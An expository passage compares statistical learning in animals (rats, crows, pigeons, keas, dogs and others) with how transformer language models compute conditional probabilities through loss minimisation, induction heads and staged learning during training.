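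Baboons that follow a moving target on a touchscreen get faster when its positions repeat in fixed triplets, but the steps within a triplet are both frequent and predictable, so the improvement could reflect either. Newly hatched chicks learn visual patterns without reward. In *Spontaneous Learning of Visual Structures in Domestic Chicks* (2018), chicks that had grown up with a row of three shapes could tell it from the same shapes in another order. They had never seen the other order, so they could have relied on frequency alone. *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex* (2020) reports that even chicks of different breeds differ in what they learn, so comparisons between species need caution.

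Dogs are the important exception. Boros and colleagues (2021) played them a speech stream that varied word frequency and transitional probability separately, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. An early response, 220 to 470 milliseconds after a string began, depended on transitional probability. A later one, at 590 to 790 milliseconds, depended on both statistics. The dogs received no reward for telling the strings apart. These responses don't show that dogs use the differences between strings to find words, but they are evidence against the idea that only humans pick up conditional probabilities from listening.

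Mice provide a second hint. Tabas and colleagues describe an enclosure in which entering one room always triggered a sound. Over six days, neurons in the auditory midbrain changed the frequencies they were tuned to, whether or not the room contained a reward. This did not happen in mice for which sound and place were unrelated. The change therefore depended on whether the place predicted the sound, though it is little evidence of how finely mice distinguish between probabilities.

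### When food or shock depends on the answer

Conditioning experiments had shown long before this that rats do more than count pairings. In 1968 Robert Rescorla exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. For several groups, the probability of a shock was 0.4 during the tone and 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 during equally long periods of silence, depending on the group. Rescorla then played the tone while the rats were pressing a lever for food, since a frightened rat stops pressing.

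Rats that had received shocks only during the tone almost stopped pressing when they heard it, while those that had received shocks as often in silence as during the tone carried on. The tone and the shock had coincided equally often in all these groups, so co-occurrence frequency can't explain the difference. Neither can the conditional probability of shock given the tone, which was 0.4 in every group. The rats' fear followed contingency, ΔP, which fell from 0.4 to 0 across the groups.

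A rat can arrive at this result without subtracting one probability from another. In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from prediction error, the gap between what happens and what all the cues present together led them to expect. The cage itself is one of these cues. Let its strength be *v*(cage) and the tone's be *v*(tone). In silence only the cage predicts shock, while during the tone both do. The strengths stop drifting once the average error is zero in both situations:

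$$v_{\text{cage}}=P(\text{shock}\mid\text{silence})$$

$$v_{\text{cage}}+v_{\text{tone}}=P(\text{shock}\mid\text{tone})$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

$$v_{\text{tone}}=P(\text{shock}\mid\text{tone})-P(\text{shock}\mid\text{silence})=\Delta P$$

If shocks are as common in silence as during the tone, the animal learns to expect them from the cage alone, and the tone adds nothing to that prediction. A few adjustable links between cues and shocks are therefore enough to make an animal sensitive to contingency.

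Pigeons have passed what amounts to a frequency-balanced test with food. George, Dwyer and colleagues (2024), in *Apparent statistical inference in crows may reflect simple reinforcement learning*, describe how Roberts and colleagues (2018) trained pigeons to peck a red and a green light, one of which paid off on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. When both lights came on together, the birds at first chose the better one about 70% of the time, and about 95% of the time after ten sessions. In a second experiment both lights led to the same number of rewards, so the better light simply had fewer failures. The preference was only slightly smaller. Counts of light and food together can't produce it. (A count of failures could, and to exclude that as well an experimenter would have to equalise the failures and vary the rewards.)

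When rewarded with sugar, even honeybees can learn that each of two odours signals sugar on its own but that the two together do not. This is another exclusive-or, so bees can't solve it by linking each odour to sugar separately. They have more trouble learning order. The bees in *Honey Bees Can Use Sequence Learning to Predict Rewards* (2025) had to alternate between two feeding patterns, using their last visit to work out where the next reward would be. Only one came close to doing this without mistakes, and only after 22 visits. Others may have just gone back to wherever they had last found sugar.

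Rats thus responded to contingency when the outcome was a shock, though they ignored transitional probabilities in speech. The obvious explanation is that the shock mattered to them, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Rescorla's rats had to attend to a single tone that lasted for minutes, while Toro and Trobalón's had to follow a dozen syllables at the pace of human speech. Animals also learn a great deal without immediate reward. Aslin and Saffran give the example of young female zebra finches, which never sing their father's song but remember it and use it months later to choose a mate.

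### A chain of three events

An animal that tracks contingency might still store every relation as a direct link. Bowers and Timberlake (2017), in *Do rats learn conditional independence?*, tested this with a chain of events. A lever slid into the cage, then a ball bearing rolled along a track in the floor, then food arrived. If the lever predicts food only because it predicts the ball, a rat that can already see the ball learns nothing more about food from the lever. Food is then conditionally independent of the lever given the ball, and the rat needs to store only two links, lever to ball and ball to food.

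Twelve rats, in two groups, each saw the ball 40 times over five days. The lever came before the ball on half of these presentations. Food followed the ball half the time, and a tone followed it the other half.

| | Group 1: food | Group 1: tone | Group 2: food | Group 2: tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lever, then ball** | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **Ball without lever** | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

In both groups, the ball followed the lever 20 times and food followed the ball 20 times. A rat that had stored only those two links should react to the lever the same way in either group. But food followed the lever 75% of the time in the first group and 25% of the time in the second.

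When Bowers and Timberlake later presented the lever alone, rats in the 75% group touched it more, and rats in the 25% group stayed closer to the feeder. Bowers and Timberlake conclude that the rats had linked the lever directly to food.

Part of the evidence is weak. The 25% group stayed near the feeder even when the lever was absent, so that difference may have little to do with the lever. Touching the lever during training also made the ball come sooner, so food followed a touch more often in the 75% group, and these rats may have learned that touching led to food.

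A larger problem is that a direct link between the lever and food was correct. For the first group, the probability of food after the ball was 0.75 if the lever had come first and 0.25 if it had not. For the second group, these probabilities were reversed. Food was not conditionally independent of the lever given the ball in either group, so a rat with perfect knowledge of the probabilities would have treated the lever differently too. Bowers and Timberlake acknowledge that theories based on statistical information predict what they found. They were mainly arguing against single-effect learning theory, which holds that an animal notices only one effect of each cue and so would link the lever to the ball and overlook the food.

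The experiment shows that rats don't assume independence merely because events occur in a chain. It leaves open whether they would recognise independence when the data support it. It also doesn't separate frequency from conditional probability, because every rat saw the lever 20 times and could have counted how often food came afterwards.

Changing one link in a learned sequence after training is a more direct test. Bowers and Timberlake describe an older experiment by Holland and Ross, who trained rats on a sequence of light, tone and food, then repeatedly presented one of the two signals without food. This weakened some of the rats' reactions to the other signal, so at least part of what they had learned about one signal depended on the other. But the rats kept putting their noses into the food trough. They may have stored both the chain from light to tone to food and a direct link from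 light to food.

### Longer sequences

In studies that Petkov and ten Cate review, marmosets and macaques heard sequences of nonsense words from a grammar that allowed several different words to follow each word. Marmosets mostly responded to how closely a test sequence resembled one they had heard. Macaques also judged new sequences by the transitions from one word to the next, much as human adults did. But the incorrect sequences contained transitions that the grammar never allows, so the macaques could have detected them just by remembering which pairs of words had occurred. The macaques and many of the humans did not notice dependencies between words further apart.

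With training, some birds learn conditional relations between sounds. Zebra finches learned that a sequence beginning with A ends with B and one beginning with C ends with D, with up to three copies of another sound in between. They still responded correctly when the middle sound was new. Links between neighbouring sounds would not have helped, because the same sound came just before B and D.

Budgerigars learned to distinguish XYX patterns from XXY, and then did so with sounds they had never heard, whereas zebra finches relied on the familiar sounds. Like the infants who applied such patterns to new syllables, the budgerigars must have responded to sameness between sounds. They may have needed only to detect an immediate repetition, a simple form of sameness that XXY contains and XYX does not. Petkov and ten Cate note that human infants and adults use the same shortcut.

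Producing a sequence is harder than recognising one. Jiang and colleagues (2018) trained macaques to watch a series of positions light up on a screen and then touch them in reverse order. The first touch depends on the last position shown, the second on the one before it, and so on, so the dependencies are nested. The macaques learned to do this and extended it to sequences longer than those in training, but they needed about 10,000 trials, compared with about five demonstrations for preschool children. Part of this gap may come from the children's ability to understand what an adult is showing them, but saying only that both species can learn the structure would still leave out a large difference.

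### Judging samples and choosing between odds

The animals described so far only had to learn relations from experience, but the bucket task that long-tailed macaques failed also required statistical reasoning. Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor (2020) gave a similar task to six keas, large parrots from New Zealand. The keas had learned that they could exchange a black token for food but got nothing for an orange one. An experimenter took a token from each of two transparent jars, hid one in each hand, and let the bird choose a hand. The keas favoured the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when the other jar contained as many black tokens or more.

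A bird could do this by picking the jar that looks blacker. Two variations of the experiment make it less likely that the keas did only that. In one, a barrier inside each jar stopped the experimenter from reaching the lower tokens, and the keas chose by the proportions above it. In the other, the keas had watched one person consistently pick out black tokens from a mostly orange jar. When both people then drew from identical jars, the keas preferred that person, so they must have used what they knew about how each person chose. They may have concluded that the draws were not random, or they may just have learned to associate that person with black tokens.

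Johnston and colleagues (2023) made a similar claim about crows from a quite different task, which George and colleagues describe in detail. Two carrion crows learned that nine coloured shapes led to food with probabilities from 10% to 90%. After more than 5,000 trials with single shapes, the crows had to choose between two shapes at a time. They usually chose the one with the higher probability of food, and still did a month later. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the crows had stored nine probabilities and compared them as people compare lengths or weights, where the ratio between two quantities determines how easy they are to tell apart.

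George and colleagues explain the choices with the kind of adjustable link that can also account for the infants' results. Each shape has a link to food of strength *v*, and the probability of choosing shape 1 over shape 2 depends on the difference between their strengths:

$$v\leftarrow v+\varepsilon\,(r-v),\qquad P(\text{choose 1})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(v_1-v_2)}}$$

Here *r* is 1 for food and 0 for none, ε is the learning rate, and β determines how consistently the bird picks the stronger option. A β of 6 fit both crows best. If the strengths match the true probabilities, a bird with this β chooses correctly 65% of the time when two shapes differ by 10 percentage points and 99% of the time when they differ by 80. The model explained 72% of the variation in one crow's choices and 80% in the other's.

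The crows' choices suggest that they compared probabilities by difference rather than ratio. One crow chose the better shape almost 90% of the time with 50% against 60%, but only about 20% of the time with 10% against 20%, which should be easier if ratios mattered. When George and colleagues compared only pairs with the same difference, neither crow did worse as the two probabilities became closer in ratio.

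The crows may still have learned conditional probabilities, since *v* settles near the probability of food given the shape. But the rule doesn't record how many trials produced that value, and it yields no conclusion about cases beyond the next peck. The dispute is about reasoning, and choosing between nine familiar shapes doesn't require much reasoning.

The simple rule fits the control experiment less well than George and colleagues suggest. Two new shapes led to the same number of rewards, but one was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 40%, so the crows saw the 80% shape half as often. Both crows preferred the 80% shape, as the model predicted. But a link that changes slowly needs many trials to grow. With the learning rate fitted to the first crow, and rewards spread evenly through training, the rule gives about 90% correct choices for the similar pair in the first experiment and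 only about 58% for the pair in the control. Johnston and colleagues reported that the crows performed similarly in both experiments. Either the crows learned faster the second time, when they had two shapes to learn instead of nine, or the rule leaves out something they were doing.

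## How does a language model compute conditional probabilities?

An adjustable link between a coloured shape and its outcome may explain the crows' choices. Every trial moves the link towards the outcome, so it settles near a conditional probability. Training moves a language model's predictions in a similar way, but the cue is all the preceding text instead of one coloured shape.

### What training rewards

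At each position in the training text, the model's penalty, or loss, depends only on the probability *q* that it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss}=-\log_2 q(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

The loss is 1 bit when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits when the probability is 1/8. Jurafsky and Martin call this the cross-entropy loss, and training reduces its average over the text.

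Suppose that a passage *h* can continue in several ways, and that token *w* comes next with true probability *p*(*w*|*h*). The average loss over the possible continuations is

$$-\sum_w p(w\mid h)\log_2 q(w\mid h)=-\sum_w p(w\mid h)\log_2 p(w\mid h)+\sum_w p(w\mid h)\log_2\frac{p(w\mid h)}{q(w\mid h)}$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far *q* is from *p*. It is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every token, so the average loss is lowest when the model outputs the true conditional distribution of the next token given everything before it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses this to explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, whose predictions made with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time.

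The 1,000 pairs in the first section give a concrete case. X followed A with probability 0.8, so a model that has just read A would have these average losses:

| Probability the model gives to X after A | What the number is | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Joint probability of A and X | 3.73 |
| 0.20 | Share of all second items that are X | 1.92 |
| 0.80 | Conditional probability of X given A | 0.72 |
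| 0.99 | An overconfident guess | 1.34 |

A model that used co-occurrence frequencies as its predictions would do very badly at predicting the next word. Training pushes a network towards the probability of the next word given the whole preceding passage, but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. Most long passages occur once in the training text, with a single continuation, so a network can also lower its loss by memorising them. And a bigram model trained with the same loss would learn only the probability of the next word given the last one. How close a network gets to the full conditional probability depends on what it can compute from the passage.

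### Vectors made from pair counts

David Leslie's description of language models in terms of vectors and probabilities of co-occurrence better fits an older program, word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2vec gives each word a single vector and uses the words within a few positions of a given word as that word's contexts. It then adjusts the vectors so that multiplying a word's vector by a context's vector (taking their dot product) gives a high number for pairs found in the text and a low number for random pairs.

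What these numbers measure was unclear until Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked it out for the most popular version of the program. If the vectors are long enough, the best dot product for word *w* and context *c* is

$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}-\log k$$

where *k* is the number of random pairs used for each real one. The first term is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Word2vec therefore compresses a table with one cell for each pair of words into a much smaller set of vectors. When the vectors are too short to reproduce the whole table, training favours accuracy on the frequent pairs.

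Even this technique does more than record co-occurrence frequency. The ratio for A and X is 0.04/(0.05 × 0.2) = 4. For B and X, which occur together more often, it is 0.10/(0.5 × 0.2) = 1, which means no association. Levy and Goldberg also show that a related method compresses a table of conditional probabilities. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) explains that GloVe, another popular program, stays closer to the raw data by compressing the logarithms of the counts.

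However, these tables all have only one number per pair, so they can't capture anything that depends on a combination. The light that comes on for a tone or a click but not for both has no mutual information with either sound alone, so its entries would be zero. A transformer also starts with one fixed vector per token, but its layers then change each vector according to the passage around it.

### How attention works

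To carry information from one position to another, an attention head turns the vector at each position into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head compares the query at *i* with the key at every position up to and including *i*. The better the match, the more of that position's value it passes on:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,\text{value}_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,\text{query}_i\cdot\text{key}_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\,\text{query}_i\cdot\text{key}_m/\sqrt d}}$$

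Here *d* is the number of entries in the query vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with *d*. The attention weights α add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Because of the exponential, a position whose score is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times as much weight.

An attention head can select positions by their content or by their location, such as one token back. A feedforward network usually follows the heads in each layer and processes what they have gathered. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes both kinds of selection and the feedforward network.

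Training fixes the numbers that turn a vector into a query, key or value, but the attention weights change with each input. A trained model can therefore respond to regularities that appear only in its prompt. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning, in which the prompt improves the model's predictions without changing its trained weights.

### Counting in two steps

In the sequence A B A C A B A, four of the seven tokens are A, so predicting the next token from frequency alone gives A a probability of 4/7. But the sequence ends in A, and the earlier A's were followed by B twice, C once and never by another A. This gives conditional probabilities of 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and 0 for A.

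Two attention heads in successive layers can do this second calculation. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and adds a record of that token to its own vector. In the second, the last position attends to earlier positions whose recorded token matches its own token, and averages the tokens at those positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
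| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Recorded token before it | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Attention from position 7 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The average of B, C and B is two-thirds B and one-third C. The head computes these conditional probabilities without separately dividing one count by another, because attention weights always add up to 1.

In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues described the basic form of this circuit, which they called an induction head. It finds an earlier copy of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) calls the version that averages over all earlier copies a statistical induction head, and proves that two layers with one attention head each are enough to build one.

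### Learning to count from scratch

Edelman and colleagues then tested whether training produces this circuit. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains with two or three states, drawing each sequence from a new chain with random transition probabilities. The networks therefore could not store the right probabilities in their weights and had to estimate them from each sequence.

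The best possible estimate is close to a simple formula. If state *i* has occurred *N* times with something after it, and state *j* followed it *c* times, the probability of *j* after *i* is

$$P(j\mid i)\approx\frac{c+1}{N+k}$$

where *k* is the number of states. In the sequence above, this gives B 1/2, C 1/3 and A 1/6. The extra 1s reflect the fact that any set of transition probabilities was equally likely at the outset. They make little difference once the counts are large.

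The networks reached this solution in stages. At first they gave every state the same probability. They soon began to predict from how common each state was in the sequence, which gives answer A in the example. They kept doing this for a long time before the loss suddenly fell again, almost to the best possible value. By then their predictions closely matched the conditional probabilities, and their attention patterns matched the two steps in the table. Transformers with one layer never reached this last stage.

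The frequency of single states seems to have slowed the networks' learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains in which this frequency was uninformative, the networks learned the conditional solution much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

A plausible explanation for the long plateau is that one head must record the previous token and another must search for that record, and neither helps without the other. Gibson and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer and found that two slight statistical biases still push both heads in the right direction. One is that a random chain is a little more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left, so attending to the previous position helps slightly from the start. Once both heads are strong enough to support each other, the loss drops sharply.

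Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers with three heads per layer on sequences in which the next token depended on the previous two. These networks learned to use single tokens, then pairs, then triplets, and their predictions again came close to the best possible. Networks with one head per layer learned to use pairs but not triplets.

### When the exact context is rare

Longer contexts have fewer earlier occurrences to count, a problem n-gram models have always had. In A B A C A B A, the last two tokens, B A, have occurred together only once before, followed by C. A strict count would therefore give C a probability of 1 based on a single observation. Designers of n-gram models deal with this by smoothing the estimates, either by blending in evidence from shorter contexts or by adding a small made-up count to every possible continuation.

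Transformers learn to do both. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer transformer can weigh every earlier position by how well its context matches the present one. Several heads in the first layer record the tokens one back, two back and so on. The head in the second layer then counts how many of them match. In the simplest case, if *n* of the recorded tokens match at position *s*, the token there gets a weight proportional to

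$$e^{\beta n_s}$$

where β determines how much a match counts. In the example, C at position 4 matches on both tokens, B at position 6 matches only on the more recent one, and the three A's at positions 3, 5 and 7 match on neither.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With β at 0, the head ignores context and gives the plain frequencies of the last five tokens. With a very large β, it counts only exact matches. The same circuit can therefore produce a frequency, a strict conditional probability or something in between. It can also use a match two tokens back even when the token in between differs, which standard n-gram smoothing doesn't do.

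The made-up counts come from a marker that many models place at the start of every text. Because the marker is always there, attention to it can add the same small amount to every continuation. If the head counts only exact matches but adds 1 to the count of each of the three tokens, the probability of C falls from 1 to 1/2.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of five symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous two. Without a start marker, the networks blended in evidence from partial matches, earlier contexts that shared only one of the two previous symbols, while with a start marker they added fixed made-up counts to the real ones. Both methods came close to the best possible predictions. In another experiment, what followed a pair of symbols tended to resemble what followed the second symbol alone. The networks then used partial matches even with a start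 marker, gave more weight to the more recent symbol, and predicted better than any fixed made-up count that D'Angelo and colleagues tried. A hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers did equally well. An ordinary two-layer transformer, including its feedforward network, showed the same attention patterns.

### Counting the input or recognising its source

A network can also give correct conditional probabilities by using ones stored during training, without estimating them from its input. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on fixed sets of ten-state Markov chains and varied the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them. They identified which chain had produced a sequence and used that chain's stored transition probabilities. These networks failed on chains outside the training set. With more chains, the networks developed a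 statistical induction head and could also predict new chains.

The memorising circuit also begins with each position copying the token before it. A feedforward network then turns each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. This average identifies the chain, and a second feedforward network combines the average with the current token to predict the next one. Gibson and colleagues took the average from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities.

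The two circuits compete during training, and the one that forms first tends to dominate. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the number of chains needed for it to appear. Making memorisation easier, by giving the network the identity of each chain, raised that number about tenfold. With between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, an induction head formed first, but the network memorised the chains after enough further training.

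On a familiar chain, both circuits can predict well, and the memorising one needs less of the sequence to do so. Only unfamiliar chains show whether a network can estimate new conditional probabilities. (The averaging circuit can also learn to do this, if it has enough capacity and sees enough different chains.)

### Finding structure behind the pairs

Estimating each transition separately wastes data when the transitions are related. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) generated sequences with related transitions and compared transformers with an ideal predictor. This predictor knew how the sequences were generated but not the probabilities used for any particular sequence. No predictor with the same information can do better on average.

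In one task, each of 16 symbols stood for a combination of two hidden values, one with two possibilities and the other with eight. Each value changed according to its own Markov chain, and the assignment of symbols to combinations was different in every sequence. A table of transitions between the 16 symbols has 240 independent probabilities, but the two hidden chains have only 58 between them, so a predictor that infers the chains can learn much faster.

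| Predictor | Extra loss after 1,024 tokens, in bits |
|---|---|
| Best pair counter, ignoring the hidden values | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Ideal predictor | 0.038 |

The extra loss is relative to a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The two-layer networks did slightly worse than a good pair counter. The eight-layer networks did far better than the pair counter and almost matched the ideal predictor, so they must have used the relations between transitions. The networks differed in both training and depth, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

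Feder and Urbanke also found that transformers make the mistakes expected of a learner that assumes this structure. They trained networks on 64 symbols with a fixed assignment to pairs of hidden values, then shuffled the symbols. A model that counts pairs of adjacent symbols would eventually learn the new transitions, but the ideal predictor for the original task can't, because it still assumes two separate chains. On one set of sequences, the ideal predictor's remaining extra loss was 2.237 bits in theory, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits.

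The structure can even help predict what follows a token that has not appeared earlier in the sequence. In another task, some symbols were more common than others after every symbol, and these common symbols varied between sequences. When a symbol appeared for the first time, a transformer predicted what would follow it 0.793 bits better than a uniform guess. In a control task where the transitions shared no such preference, the gain was less than 0.0005 bits. The transformer had used what followed other symbols to predict what would follow a new one, which is a simple kind of statistical reasoning.

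### Do real language models use these circuits?

The networks described so far were trained only on artificial sequences, but models trained on ordinary text also have induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, sequences of random tokens. The sequences consisted of chunks containing the same tokens in different orders, such as *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a*. Counting what followed *c* would help little, because *c* comes before *a* in one chunk and before *b* in another.

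All three models learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. When Saanum and colleagues disabled the induction heads, the two smaller models predicted no better than chance and the largest did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the models used induction heads to compute conditional probabilities in sequences they could not have memorised.

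Among these heads, those in early layers did not distinguish between earlier copies of the current token, but those in later layers attended to the copies that had occurred in the right kind of chunk. To find out how, Saanum and colleagues disabled a head, one layer before a selective head, that attended to the previous token. The selective head still attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick the right ones. However, the previous two or three tokens are often enough to identify a chunk, so much of this task needs only longer n-grams. The models also handled sequences in which the chunks formed larger repeating groups, where short n-grams are less useful.

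The same selectivity appeared in ordinary English. A prompt mentioned San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and ended with an unfinished sentence about seeing the Alamo and liking "San". A selective head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head attended to both about equally.

Induction heads explain only part of what language models do with a prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, followed by a new case. Performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples share. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads but not function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling heads at random.

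Earlier research had given induction heads a larger role, partly because it used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the compatible result that disabling induction heads has a larger effect later in a text, while the effect of disabling function-vector heads levels off.

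The two kinds of head may be related. Many function-vector heads start as induction heads and change during training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. Function vectors also resemble the average that identifies a chain in the small networks of Gibson and colleagues, who suggest that large models may work similarly.

Feedforward networks matter as well as attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight of the small models it examined. But disabling the feedforward network in the same layer as the strongest induction head reduced the models' ability to copy from the prompt at least as much as disabling the head itself.

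The largest model that Yin and Steinhardt studied was far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and the importance of different heads changed with size across their models. Counting over the prompt also can't supply a continuation that the prompt doesn't contain. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* and gives a high probability to "Charles". The name isn't in the prompt, so that conditional probability has to come from the weights.

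## In what order do models learn simple and complex statistics?

The small transformers trained on Markov chains predicted from the frequency of single states during a long plateau in training. Models trained on ordinary text also begin by predicting from frequency. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of models at different points in training. The models included transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights and two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV.

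### From word frequencies to longer runs

Michaelov and colleagues took about 78,000 words from sentences absent from the training text. For each word, they compared the log-probability a model gave it with one estimated from counts in that model's training text. The simplest estimate used only the word's own frequency. The others used its conditional probability after the previous one, two, three or four words, with a shorter run if the longer one had never occurred.

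In every model, the correlation with word frequency peaked first, then the correlation with pairs, then those with longer runs. As the predictions moved closer to longer runs, they moved away from shorter ones, especially in the larger models. The kind of network made little difference. When Michaelov and colleagues trained all three kinds on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

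A second analysis combined the word's frequency, its probability after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Together these explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities when the influence of frequency was at its peak. After that the share fell, but it stayed above half even in the largest models. The 98% figure therefore describes models that had learned little beyond frequency. Any good predictor of English will agree with n-gram counts much of the time, so the later figure doesn't mean that half of what a trained model does is counting.

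Michaelov and colleagues also conclude that trained models still give frequent words too much probability. Their regression is weak evidence for this, because counts of five-word runs are noisy, so word frequency would help to predict even the true probabilities. The evidence that models retain frequency information in some form is stronger. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all encode word frequencies along a single direction in their vectors. The Pythia models acquired this encoding within a few thousand training steps.

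In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed one small model more closely. It had two layers of attention heads, no feedforward networks and about 3 million weights.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions came to match the conditional probability of the next token given the present one |
| 900 to 6,500 | The model began to use token positions and learned common runs of three and four tokens |
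| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads developed, and the model got better at using earlier text |

At about step 900, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats (about 0.4 bits) of the best possible match to the pair statistics. The model learned which tokens usually follow which in its training text before it could count what followed a token in the current input. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they retrained the model from different starting weights, but they don't claim that all transformers develop this way.

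### How much can n-gram rules reproduce?

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how often counting leads to the same prediction as the model, which a correlation doesn't measure. The model was a transformer with 160 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. Each counting rule looks up what followed similar contexts in the training text, and it can keep each token of the context, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. For "the tired dog", one rule looks up the whole phrase, another looks up "the dog", and a third looks up "the", any one token, then "dog".

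For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model had the same most probable token. The table compares this method with a fixed one that always uses the longest matching run of recent tokens.

| Maximum tokens of context | Fixed method | Best rule without gaps or wildcards | Best of all the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
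| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 65.6% | 78.0% |

The 78% figure overstates what counting can do, because Nguyen picked the best of up to 378 rules after seeing the model's prediction. Some rules will match by luck, and the method gives no way to choose the right rule in advance. The fixed method gives a fairer idea of what simple counting achieves. Even with hindsight, the best rule chose a different token from the model in 22% of cases, and in about a third of cases for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. Nguyen therefore says that the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them.

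Even a perfect match would not have shown that the model knows only co-occurrence, because each rule gives a conditional probability. A rule with seven tokens of context can also capture order and some combinations of tokens. But the rules cannot represent categories, because they match either particular tokens or any token.

Nguyen found the same order of learning as Michaelov and colleagues. The model's predictions first moved closer to the rules that use up to four tokens of context, then moved away from them. Its predictions kept getting closer to the rules that use six and seven tokens.

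### Broad categories before narrow ones

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott's artificial language tests a different kind of simplicity. It has four categories, M, N, P and Q, with 40 tokens each, and the core of every string has one token from each category, in that order. N, P and Q each divide into two halves. A token from N1 is always followed by one from P1, and then one from Q1. The same holds for N2, P2 and Q2. P and Q divide further into quarters of ten tokens, and each quarter of P is always followed by a particular quarter of Q, such as P11 by Q11. A filler token before or after the core prevents a token's position from revealing its category.

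Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained a small transformer on 95% of the 320,000 possible cores and saved it every 1,000 steps. They checked whether the vectors for P and Q tokens formed clusters. The table gives the steps by which clusters had appeared at each level, and the probabilities that a model that had learned exactly that much should assign after a P11 token.

| Finest distinction learned | Learned by step | Tokens still possible | Probability of each |
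|---|---|---|---|
| Q follows P | 24,000 | 40 | 0.025 |
| Q1 follows P1 | 69,000 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Q11 follows P11 | 134,000 | 10 | 0.10 |

As a check, they trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each gave to the correct category, half and quarter in strings it had not seen. On average, the probability of the category approached 1 first, then the half, then the quarter. Part of this order was inevitable, because the category Q contains the half Q1, which contains the quarter Q11, and a larger group can never have a lower probability than a smaller one inside it. But the three probabilities did not rise together, as they would have if the models had learned the quarters first.

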